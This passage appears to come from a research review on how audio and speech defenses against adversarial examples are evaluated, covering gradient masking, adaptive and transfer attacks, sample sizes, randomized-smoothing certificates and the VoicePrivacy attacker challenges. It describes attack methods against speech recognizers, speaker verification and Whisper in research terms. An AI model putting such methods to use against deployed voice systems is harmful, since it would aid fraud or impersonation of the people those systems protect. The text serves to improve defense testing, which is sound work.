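Audio researchers have also often used short attacks. Joshi and colleagues apparently used seven steps in their main speaker recognition tests, and the attacks on SpeechGuard used at most 100. The WaveGuard test used 5,000.

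### Hard to optimize doesn't mean robust

One of the twelve image defenses deliberately used a component whose output jumps when the input changes slightly, which makes gradients useless. Audio researchers rarely do this on purpose, but codecs, phase reconstruction and long chains of diffusion steps can have the same effect.

The usual checks may not reveal the problem. On 50 clips, Prescott and colleagues varied the number of random draws, the amount of added noise and the number of steps in their BPDA attack on neural codecs. The overall pattern didn't change, which would normally suggest the attack had reached its limit, but a better gradient then changed it substantially. Wu and colleagues' check on AudioPure has the same limitation.

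A clearer warning sign is an adaptive attack that does little better than an ordinary one that ignores the defense. An informed attacker can always run the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse is faulty. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of another of the thirteen defenses, Mixup Inference, because its accuracy was 63 percent under the ordinary attack and about 57 percent under the adaptive one. In audio, BPDA attacks on low-bit-rate codecs, neural codecs and Griffin-Lim did no better than ordinary attacks, or did worse.

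### Randomness that the attack doesn't average

Mixup Inference blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. To attack it, its designers generated several adversarial examples for the same image and then averaged them, whereas EOT would have averaged the gradients at every step of the attack. If the attack that produced the examples doesn't work, their average is unlikely to work either.

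Jayashankar and colleagues did not report averaging over dropout's random choices, and 50 draws per step were too few for FeCo. Failing to average can also make a defense look weaker than it is, as may have happened with SpeechGuard.

### Noise levels and what people hear

Decibel measurements alone are not enough to support the argument, made by several teams, that an adaptive attack fails in practice if it needs noise that people can hear. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses loud adversarial noise to keep both people and speech recognizers from making out sensitive words in recordings. Its protected clips have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8 dB on one dataset and −12.4 dB on another, yet their PESQ speech-quality scores are close, at 2.60 and 2.41.

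Listeners may also hear noise without recognizing an attack, because they can't tell from its loudness whether it will change the transcript. Prescott and colleagues compared adversarial noise with random noise under the same limit, 0.005 of full scale. PESQ scores were 2.85 for the adversarial noise and 2.97 for the random noise, so the two probably sound about equally bad, but Whisper's word error rate was 77 percent with the adversarial noise and 5.5 percent with the random noise.

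### Small samples

Many audio tests use 50 to 100 clips. If an attack fails on all of 100 clips, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which may be enough for someone who can try many recordings. Repeated trials can also make a sample look larger than it is. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 60 loudspeaker trials per language for music that makes a translation system output a chosen sentence, but these were repeated tests of only six pieces of music.

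But sampling error doesn't explain most of the failures in the opening table. With 100 clips, a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The success rate against ALMGuard rose by more than 60 points when the attack took the defense into account. Testing the same weak attacks on more clips would have measured their success rate more precisely, without showing how often an adaptive attack succeeds.

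### What is different about audio

Speech recognizers output discrete text, and the edit distance between two transcripts has no gradient. Yang and colleagues relied on this to argue that the temporal dependency detector was hard to attack. Pizarro and colleagues likewise note that an attacker can't optimize PVP's score directly. In both cases, the ordinary transcription loss was enough to beat the detector.

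The length of audio inputs both helps and hinders an attacker. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker has more values to adjust. But the attacker may also have to control dozens of characters, and each step takes more memory and time, which can lead researchers to run weaker tests. Prescott and colleagues attacked 1,000 clips with ordinary PGD but only 500 with the adaptive attacks, and skipped the two lowest noise limits for BPDA.

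Codecs make the gradient problem worse because they combine rounding with changes in timing or waveform shape, a combination that the simplest form of BPDA handles badly. Attackers often have to build an approximation for the specific codec, as Prescott and colleagues did with SoftVQ-PGD.

Adaptive attacks require specialists, and few seem to attack other people's audio defenses. Two groups independently re-tested the image purifier DiffPure in 2023 and got nearly the same figure, lower than the published one. The main result of AudioPure, published that same year, still has not had an equivalent test. No well-known outside study has run a full adaptive attack on WaveGuard's Mel version, FeCo with adversarial training, or ALMGuard. Some audio defenses may therefore have lasted longer than image defenses simply because fewer people have tried to break them.

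### Is audio harder to attack than images?

The best evidence that audio is harder comes from transfer attacks, which build an adversarial example on one model and use it on another. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) notes that most papers on audio attacks did not test transfer, and that most of those that did found that it failed. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites a result in which targeted examples made for one copy of DeepSpeech 2 did not work on another copy that differed only in the random seed used for training.

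*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* suggests that adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognizers because they fit one model's internal features too closely, and because speech recognizers differ from one another more than image classifiers do. Transfer is also poor in speaker recognition, where *QFA2SR* reports that earlier transfer attacks succeeded less than 6 percent of the time against most targets. Models trained on different recordings learn different ranges of voices, so a clip tuned to one model may have no adversarial effect on another.

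*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that something inherent in speech recognition stops adversarial clips from transferring between systems. It attributes earlier failures to attacks that gave the target phrase weak features. Its experiments produced clips that transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's Bing speech service, which shows that transfer is possible but not that it is reliable. Still, if the obstacle lies in the attack method, a defender can't count on it to last.

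There is much less evidence that audio is harder to attack with full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack produced every target phrase they tried, and the speech detector among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed on every clip. Forcing an exact sentence through a purifier may be an exception, since attacks have mostly failed so far, but those attacks were short.

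Poor transfer also hurts defenders. Protective noise against voice cloning is a transfer attack, because the speaker doesn't know which system the cloner will use. AntiFake's noise was much less effective against cloning systems that its encoders didn't cover.

### The same habits in 2025 and 2026

Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs an end-of-text marker. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) added less than a second of noise to the start of recordings to make Whisper output that marker immediately. They then tried a low-pass filter on a small version of the model and concluded that the filter could be an effective defense.

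The noise had been optimized without the filter. A low-pass filter is differentiable, so an attacker could include it in the optimization. The filter worked best in a narrow range of cutoffs, from 6.5 to 7 kHz, but Wong and Shen acknowledge that they ran most experiments once, on a small set of recordings, so this pattern could be due to chance.

Liu, Wu and colleagues drew the broader conclusion, from similar evidence, that resisting such attacks is feasible if cost is no concern. Reducing the audio to 8 bits cut the success of their perturbations from 52 of 60 attempts to 12, but they did not optimize the attack through the 8-bit conversion. They had simulated playback distortions while making the music for their loudspeaker test, and an attacker would prepare for a filter in the same way.

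*IO-RAE* reverses the usual roles by using adversarial noise to protect the speaker. Zhu and colleagues ran their protected clips through seven standard filters and codecs, and speech recognizers still got the sensitive words wrong at least 98.5 percent of the time. They described the method as reliable in real-world applications, but they did not test it against an eavesdropper who knows how it works. The protected file contains the data that an authorized listener uses to restore the original, and Zhu and colleagues mention no secret key in their published recovery steps, so an eavesdropper might be able to follow the same steps.

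In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test their detector against an attack they called adaptive. They trained the detector, which separates genuine from synthetic speech, with adversarial noise between 4 and 8 kHz. They assumed that an informed attacker would avoid this range and put all the noise below 4 kHz. The attack raised the detector's equal error rate from 0.53 to 7.93 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for a model without their additions. They wrote that this proves the detector doesn't merely rely on gradient masking.

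The experiment can't prove that. An attacker who can change every frequency can do everything this attacker did and more, but Cui and colleagues tested full-range PGD only at a lower noise limit. They don't say how many steps the adaptive attack took, and they report no black-box attack, which is one way to expose gradient masking. The detector may well be more robust than the model they compared it with, but the test doesn't show how much more.

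Other recent researchers are more careful. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) warns that attackers can bypass audio purifiers, including diffusion models, by computing gradients through them. Pizarro and colleagues state that, like PVP, all existing detectors are vulnerable to an attacker who optimizes against them.

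### How surveys describe broken defenses

Surveys can repeat claims that the evidence no longer supports. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on the safety of robots and other physical agents. Its section on defenses for speech systems lists the temporal dependency detector, AudioPure and AntiFake without mentioning the later attacks on them. It also lists quantization, smoothing and down-sampling as defenses, citing a paper in which Yang and colleagues broke all three with attack success rates of at least 90 percent.

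A table in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes AudioPure as effective, FeCo with adversarial training as robust, and WaveGuard as able to detect adversarial audio without retraining the model. These entries give no results under adaptive attack. The descriptions may be true, since all three defenses work against many ordinary attacks, but a reader choosing a defense from the table couldn't tell which attackers it would stop.

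### Attackers with less access

One can reasonably object to judging every defense by a white-box attacker. Banks don't publish their speaker recognition models, and transfer attacks on such models have often failed. An attacker who plays audio through a loudspeaker also has to overcome distortion from the room and the microphone. Liu, Wu and colleagues optimized their music for playback and placed the microphone 50 centimeters from the loudspeaker, but their success rate still ranged from 42 to 78 percent depending on the language, model and recording device.

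Forcing the attacker to make more queries can matter too. FAKEBOB needed about 4,300 queries on average against one undefended speaker recognition system. If a randomized defense forced the attacker to repeat each query 100 times, the attack would need about 430,000. At one query per second, it would take about five days instead of 72 minutes.

But some of this protection would exist without the defense. A bank that allows ten attempts a day would stop both versions of that attack. To show that a defense helps against a weaker attacker, its designers have to compare the defended and undefended systems under the same restrictions. They also need to test with a strong attack, or they may overstate how much harder the defense makes an attack, as the BPDA tests of low-bit-rate codecs did.

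Many of the systems in these cases are public, including Whisper, many audio-language models and AudioSeal's released detector, so their defenses can't rely on attackers having limited access. Voice cloners work offline and can try a recording as often as they like. Defenses should also be judged against the claims their designers made. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke claimed robustness against white-box attackers, so a white-box attack was a fair test. Das and colleagues, by contrast, assumed an attacker who didn't know about the compression.

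Tests against weaker attackers can support a claim that a defense stops particular existing attacks, or that a particular attack needs a measured amount of extra noise or queries. They can also support using a defense on a private system whose operator limits queries, if the tests reflect those limits. They can't support an unqualified claim that a defense is robust. For example, ALMGuard's 2.9 percent figure is useful evidence about attackers who don't know the defense is there, but little evidence about those who do.

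## Evaluation standards that would expose a weak defense

A few extra experiments would have revealed most of these weaknesses before publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) listed many such experiments in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but nearly all of the list applies to audio. They also warned against following it mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defenses fail to satisfy them all.

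Basic checks on the attack should come first. If the attack fails one, its designers need to fix it before drawing any conclusion about the defense.

### A claim that an experiment could disprove

Designers should first state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how often the defense will stop that attacker. Without these limits, Carlini and colleagues argue, a claim is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. A testable claim might be that an attacker who knows the model and the defense, and can change each sample by at most 66 units, gets a chosen command transcribed on fewer than 5 percent of clips, while the defense rejects fewer than 1 percent of genuine clips. The ALMGuard team described a 66 to 69 percent success rate for adaptive attacks as strong robustness, which they could hardly have done if they had committed to a number like this.

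A precise claim also protects the designers. Someone who beats the defense with ten times the permitted noise may have learned something useful, but hasn't disproved the claim.

A defense's robustness claim should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Designers can keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from queries. Random noise that a defense generates anew for each clip meets both conditions. The weights of a watermark detector are harder to replace, because a new detector may not find the marks in clips that are already public. A claim about protective noise has to cover purifiers that attackers train after the tool is released.

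### The whole system and the right loss

The attack should target everything between the incoming audio and the final decision. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent through the full defense and adding complexity only when that fails, because the failure of a simple attack is easier to diagnose. The concatenation attack on the temporal dependency detector would not have met this standard, because it never optimized the joined clip.

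The loss must also be consistent, meaning that any clip that minimizes it is a successful attack. Suppose a speaker recognition system accepts scores above 0.5, and a detector flags any clip whose score changes by more than 0.1 after filtering. A loss that only pushes the scores before and after filtering above 0.5 could reach its minimum at 0.9 and 0.7, and the detector would still flag the clip. Adding a penalty for differences above 0.1 fixes this, but the FraudWhistler test lacked a similar term.

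If part of the defense has no useful gradient, designers should try more than one approximation and check that following each one's gradient reduces the real system's loss. Prescott and colleagues noticed that BPDA did little to reduce the loss it was optimizing, which led them to a better attack on neural codecs.

Carlini and colleagues suggest testing new attack code on a defense that others have already broken, or on one that is weak by design. If an attack can't beat simple quantization, its failure against a new defense is not evidence that the defense works. This check might have exposed the suspected coding mistake in the combination attack on the temporal dependency detector.

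### Whether the attack has reached its limit

An attack should succeed on every clip when the noise has no limit. This test is easy to run and would have revealed the weak searches used against the temporal dependency detector, WaveGuard's LPC version and FeCo. The success rate should also never fall as the noise limit rises.

Next, designers should keep doubling the number of attack steps until the success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The 50-step test of AudioPure in speaker verification would have failed this check. A plateau isn't enough to show that the attack is strong, though, because an attack with a bad gradient also stops improving.

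The adaptive attack should succeed more often than the ordinary one, and designers should compare the two clip by clip. Suppose each attack succeeds on 40 of 100 clips. An attacker who can run both will break 40 clips if the attacks succeed on the same ones, but 80 if they have no clips in common. The average success rate is 40 percent in both cases, so the main figure should instead count a clip as broken if any attack breaks it.

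For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues recommend first holding the randomness constant. If the attack still fails, it has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once the attack works, designers can restore the randomness and average the gradients over more and more draws until the success rate levels off. They should test the finished clips on fresh draws, so that the attack can't benefit from adapting to particular ones.

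Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, show that an attack on a randomized defense can be stronger when it averages gradients. Their defense adds different random noise to 16 copies of a recording, transcribes each copy, and combines the transcripts by voting on each word. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, an untargeted attack raised the word error rate to 29 percent without averaging and to 34 percent when it averaged 16 gradients.

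### Attacks that don't need the defense's gradient

Designers should also run a gradient-free attack, since it is a sign of gradient masking if that attack outperforms the white-box one. Some gradient-free attacks use only the system's final output, which makes them slow but hard for a defense to block by accident.

Passing this test means less for a random defense, because randomness also disrupts most gradient-free attacks. It also means less for full transcription, because the attack itself can be weak there. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* describes a genetic attack that other researchers designed to change one spoken keyword into another. The attack repeatedly keeps and recombines the most promising perturbations. Making it produce a whole chosen sentence was too hard, so the 2022 tests required only wrong words. Even then, it raised the WER by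 just 8 to 20 percentage points at an SNR of 20 dB.

Transfer attacks also avoid the defense's gradient, because they use examples made on a substitute model. A good first substitute is the same model without the defense, with examples that it gets wrong with high confidence. Chen and colleagues used this method to find that MP3 compression gave less protection than their BPDA results had suggested.

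In speech recognition, the choice of substitute strongly affects whether an attack transfers. In the 2022 tests, targeted examples hardly transferred between models trained separately from scratch. But when two models were adapted for transcription from the same wav2vec 2.0 encoder, which learns from unlabeled audio, untargeted examples made on one raised the other's WER to 80 percent or more. Some targeted examples also partly transferred, producing transcripts with a WER of 48 percent measured against the attacker's phrase. A designer who tests only unrelated models could therefore miss an attack that would work on many deployed systems.

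### Noise levels and listening tests

A success rate at one noise limit leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Designers should plot the attack's success rate against the noise level until the attack always succeeds. For an attack with no noise limit, they should report how much noise it needs to succeed. The table shows this for Olivier and Raj's defense, using a targeted attack on 100 LibriSpeech clips. The smoothed models were also trained on noisy speech, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise the defense adds.

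| Defense of DeepSpeech 2 | WER on clean speech | SNR the attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 14 dB |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 8 dB |

Compared with no defense, the stronger smoothing forced the attacker to use about nine times the noise amplitude. The weaker version gained only 2 dB over MP3 compression. A better attack might need less noise, but with these figures a reader can weigh the extra noise an attacker needs against the extra errors the defense causes on clean speech.

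If the designers argue that people would notice the noise, they need a listening test. Listeners should hear a mix of adversarial clips, clean clips, and clips with equally loud random noise, and say which ones they would distrust. FraudWhistler's test apparently lacked the clean clips.

Detectors also need a test on speech from noisy places, which the designers of the PVP hybrids did not run.

### How many clips a test needs

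Suppose an attack fails on all 50 clips in a test. If its true success rate is *q* and the clips are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁵⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If an attack fails on all 50 clips in a test, the defense's designers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below about 5.8 percent. An attack that works on 5.8 percent of clips would fail on all 50 in about one such test out of 20. An attacker with that success rate who prepared 50 new clips would have a 95 percent chance that at least one worked.

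A single success in 50 raises the upper limit to 9.1 percent. A test needs 299 clips without a success to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. The same calculation applies to false alarms. A detector that accepts all 100 clean clips in a test might still reject 3 percent of genuine commands.

Many clips from a few speakers don't count as independent, and the limit applies only to the attack in the test.

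### Code and models

Designers should release the defense, the trained models and a simple command that runs the whole system on an audio clip, because few people will rebuild a defense they didn't design just to test it. When Athalye and colleagues examined image defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them.

Releasing the attack code matters just as much. Without it, Tramèr and colleagues could only guess why the original attacks on the temporal dependency detector had failed. The adversarial clips are worth releasing too, so that other researchers can measure how loud they are and try them on related systems.

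### What randomized smoothing can certify

All of these tests can miss a better attack, whereas a certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. For speech, the main way to get a certificate is randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that the AudioPure paper also tried.

If a perturbation is small compared with the added Gaussian noise, the noisy versions of the original and attacked clips overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. For a classifier, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, give the certified radius as

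R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts *p* into a number of standard deviations. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to the samples.

With σ = 0.02 of full scale and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.02 × 1.28, or about 0.026. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only about 3 units in 16-bit audio and stay within that radius. Changing every sample by 66 units would produce a perturbation about 22 times the radius.

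#### Certifying a transcript

Voting on whole sentences doesn't work, because 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produce 100 different transcripts. Olivier and Raj turned the problem into a yes-or-no question by asking whether the transcript's WER against a fixed sentence *s* is below some limit *k*. They proved that if

P[WER(f(x), s) < k] ≥ p > 0.5

where *f* includes the random noise, then for every perturbation smaller than *R* the probability stays above 0.5.

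This guarantee is real but limited. With *k* = 30 percent and a ten-word sentence, the transcript can contain two wrong words, which is enough to change the amount of a payment. Single noisy runs can also exceed the limit almost half the time. And *s* is the sentence the system chose, which may not be what the speaker said.

Computing a useful certified bound also takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence. Olivier and Raj considered that infeasible for large speech recognizers, so the results in the table above come from attacks, not from the certificate.

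#### How large the certified perturbations are

Certificates are practical for smaller tasks. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to speaker recognition. Park and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per clip to certify a model that recognizes keywords in one-second clips. The model's answers were correct and certified for about 92 percent of the clips. At the highest noise setting, the median certified perturbation was 66 dB quieter than the speech. FAKEBOB's average SNR against one speaker recognition system was 31.5 dB, which means its perturbations had roughly 50 times the amplitude of that certified median, relative to the speech.

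The number of copies limits the radius these certificates can guarantee. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, this test can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ at 99.9 percent confidence. The median radii that Park and colleagues report match that maximum at every noise setting. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum by 19 percent, to 3.81σ.

A certificate also applies only to the form of the audio to which the noise was added. In a test on environmental sounds, adding noise to the Mel spectrogram gave certified answers for 68.4 percent of clips, compared with 65.5 percent when the noise was added to the waveform. A user can't tell from the higher figure how much an attacker could change the recording. Park and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state where they added the noise, how they scaled the audio and what processing came afterwards.

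Sometimes the certificate doesn't cover the system people would use. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* presents a defense for models that listen and speak at the same time. Training with added noise cut the success rate of attacks that force a chosen response from 91.7 to 8.3 percent. The certificate applies to a different version, which combines 1,000 noisy runs for each decision. It covers noise up to about 26 dB below the level at which a listener should begin to hear it, but the main attacks used noise up to that level. The 8.3 percent figure therefore depends entirely on how strong the attacks were.

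Other guarantees cover random changes instead of the worst possible one. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) bounds the chance that a detector of synthetic speech makes a mistake. The bounds are good for mild filtering but weak for loud background noise and unfamiliar speech generators. The proofs and code behind guarantees can also contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports flaws in the design and implementation of earlier certifiers.

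### Shared tools

Shared software makes the basic tests less work to run. SpeakerGuard, from Chen and colleagues, provides speaker recognition models, datasets, attacks and defenses, along with BPDA, EOT and NES for building adaptive attacks. The robust_speech package, which accompanies *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, provides similar tools for transcription. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) scores speech recognizers on adversarial and ordinary disturbances.

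The robust_speech results show why running a standard attack isn't enough. Transformer models resisted PGD better than older, recurrent LSTM models, but the order reversed under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It produced the target phrase every time on the Transformers, at an SNR of 37 to 40 dB, but only 66 percent of the time on one LSTM model, even with much louder noise (an SNR of 14 dB). The LSTM may be harder to attack, or the attack settings, which were the same for every model, may have suited it badly. The attack needs more work before its failures can count as evidence that the model is robust.

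An attack package can't include a loss function tailored to a defense invented after the package was written. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. A designer can take the model, data and optimizer from a shared tool, but still has to work out how the particular defense might fail.

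### The VoicePrivacy attackers

The VoicePrivacy Challenge has gone further than most audio research in separating the defender from the attacker. Since 2020, teams have competed to build voice anonymizers, which replace the speaker's voice but keep the words. An attacker then uses a speaker verification system to match anonymized clips to known people. The score is the attacker's equal error rate (EER), so higher is better for the defender, and 50 percent means the attacker is guessing.

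Early results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021) reports equal error rates (EERs) above 50 percent for several systems against an attacker unaware of the anonymization. When the attacker also anonymized the recordings of the known speakers, the EER fell for every system.

By 2024, the standard attacker was much stronger. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has a copy of the anonymizer, runs it on 104,014 recordings from 921 other speakers, and retrains the verification system on the results. Contestants had to use the organizers' training scripts, so they couldn't choose a weaker attacker. Because the attacker learns from each anonymizer's output, the same procedure adapts to every entry.

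Tests with this attacker still overstated privacy. The organizers ran a separate contest for attackers, and *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries cut the EER by 25 to 44 percent relative to the baseline attacker. That would lower an EER of 40 percent to between 22 and 30 percent.

The 2026 challenge adopted a stronger attacker, trained on a large collection of converted and anonymized voices, as described in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026). *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested two anonymizers from the 2024 challenge against the earlier attacker and the new one. Under the new attacker, the EER fell from 30 to 14 percent for one anonymizer and from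 34 to 21 percent for the other. *LiveAnon* (2026) therefore reports its results against the two attackers separately.

Equal error rate (EER) is a poor measure of privacy against an attacker who needs only a few confident matches. *VoxGuard* (2025) therefore measures attackers' success at low false-positive rates. It also compares attackers that have adapted to anonymized speech with attackers that haven't.

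Researchers could use the same approach for protective noise. An organizer would run each protection tool on public speech, train a purifier on pairs of protected and clean recordings, and clone voices from the purified speech. RVCBench already provides a common set of cloning systems to build on.

### Costs and who does the attacking

Strong attacks take a lot of computation. Attacking 300 clips for 5,000 steps each requires 1.5 million gradient calculations, or about 83 hours on one graphics card if each takes 0.2 seconds. Averaging gradients over 20 random draws per step, as in the attacks on image purifiers, would take 69 days on one card or a week on ten. Designers can run the basic checks on ten or twenty clips first, and use the full set only when the attack has stopped improving.

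Finding someone with time to attack the defense may be harder. After months of work on a defense, its designers have to try their hardest to break it, and if they succeed, they may have no paper to publish. One remedy is to have a colleague who didn't help design the defense carry out the attack. Outside testers have less reason to go easy on a defense, but they also have little reason to test it at all. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-testing earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

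Contests can reward researchers for building attacks. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) offered five top teams the chance to publish and present their attacks at ICASSP 2025, a major signal processing conference. It allowed outside data and models if they were openly available and the teams declared them in advance.

Conferences and journals could also require papers to include a testable claim, working code, and the results of the checks with unlimited noise, twice as many steps, and an ordinary attack. A reviewer can read those results in a few minutes. When a paper compares its defense with earlier ones, reviewers could insist that it use results from the strongest known attacks, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

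Authors can fill in a checklist without learning much about their defense. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, answers the 2019 checklist item by item in an appendix. Its entry for adaptive attacks names two standard methods and one built for its own model. The third may well be a serious test, but a list of names doesn't explain why any of the attacks should work on this defense. It would be more useful for authors to report which attack came closest to succeeding and what they changed after it failed.

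Stricter rules could backfire if reviewers reject every defense with a weakness, because designers would then have a reason to stop improving their attacks early. The FeCo paper reported a much smaller advantage for its defense after tuning the attack against it. Venues that want honest tests have to be willing to publish such results.

### Whether standards worked for images

Requiring adaptive attacks has had mixed results in image research. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, which shows that the requirement doesn't guarantee a good attack.

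Access to code improved more clearly. The code for all thirteen defenses was either public or supplied on request, so the attackers did not have to rebuild the defenses, a step that had taken so long in 2018. Standards like this may not prevent many bad claims, but they help other researchers correct them sooner.

In 2021, Olivier and Raj counted adversarial training, smoothing with noise and methods that prove robustness among the few image defenses that had held up. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* credits shared benchmarks and baselines with much of the progress on image defenses. Speech researchers now have some of the same tools, but except in voice anonymization, they have few regular contests in which outsiders try to break a defense.
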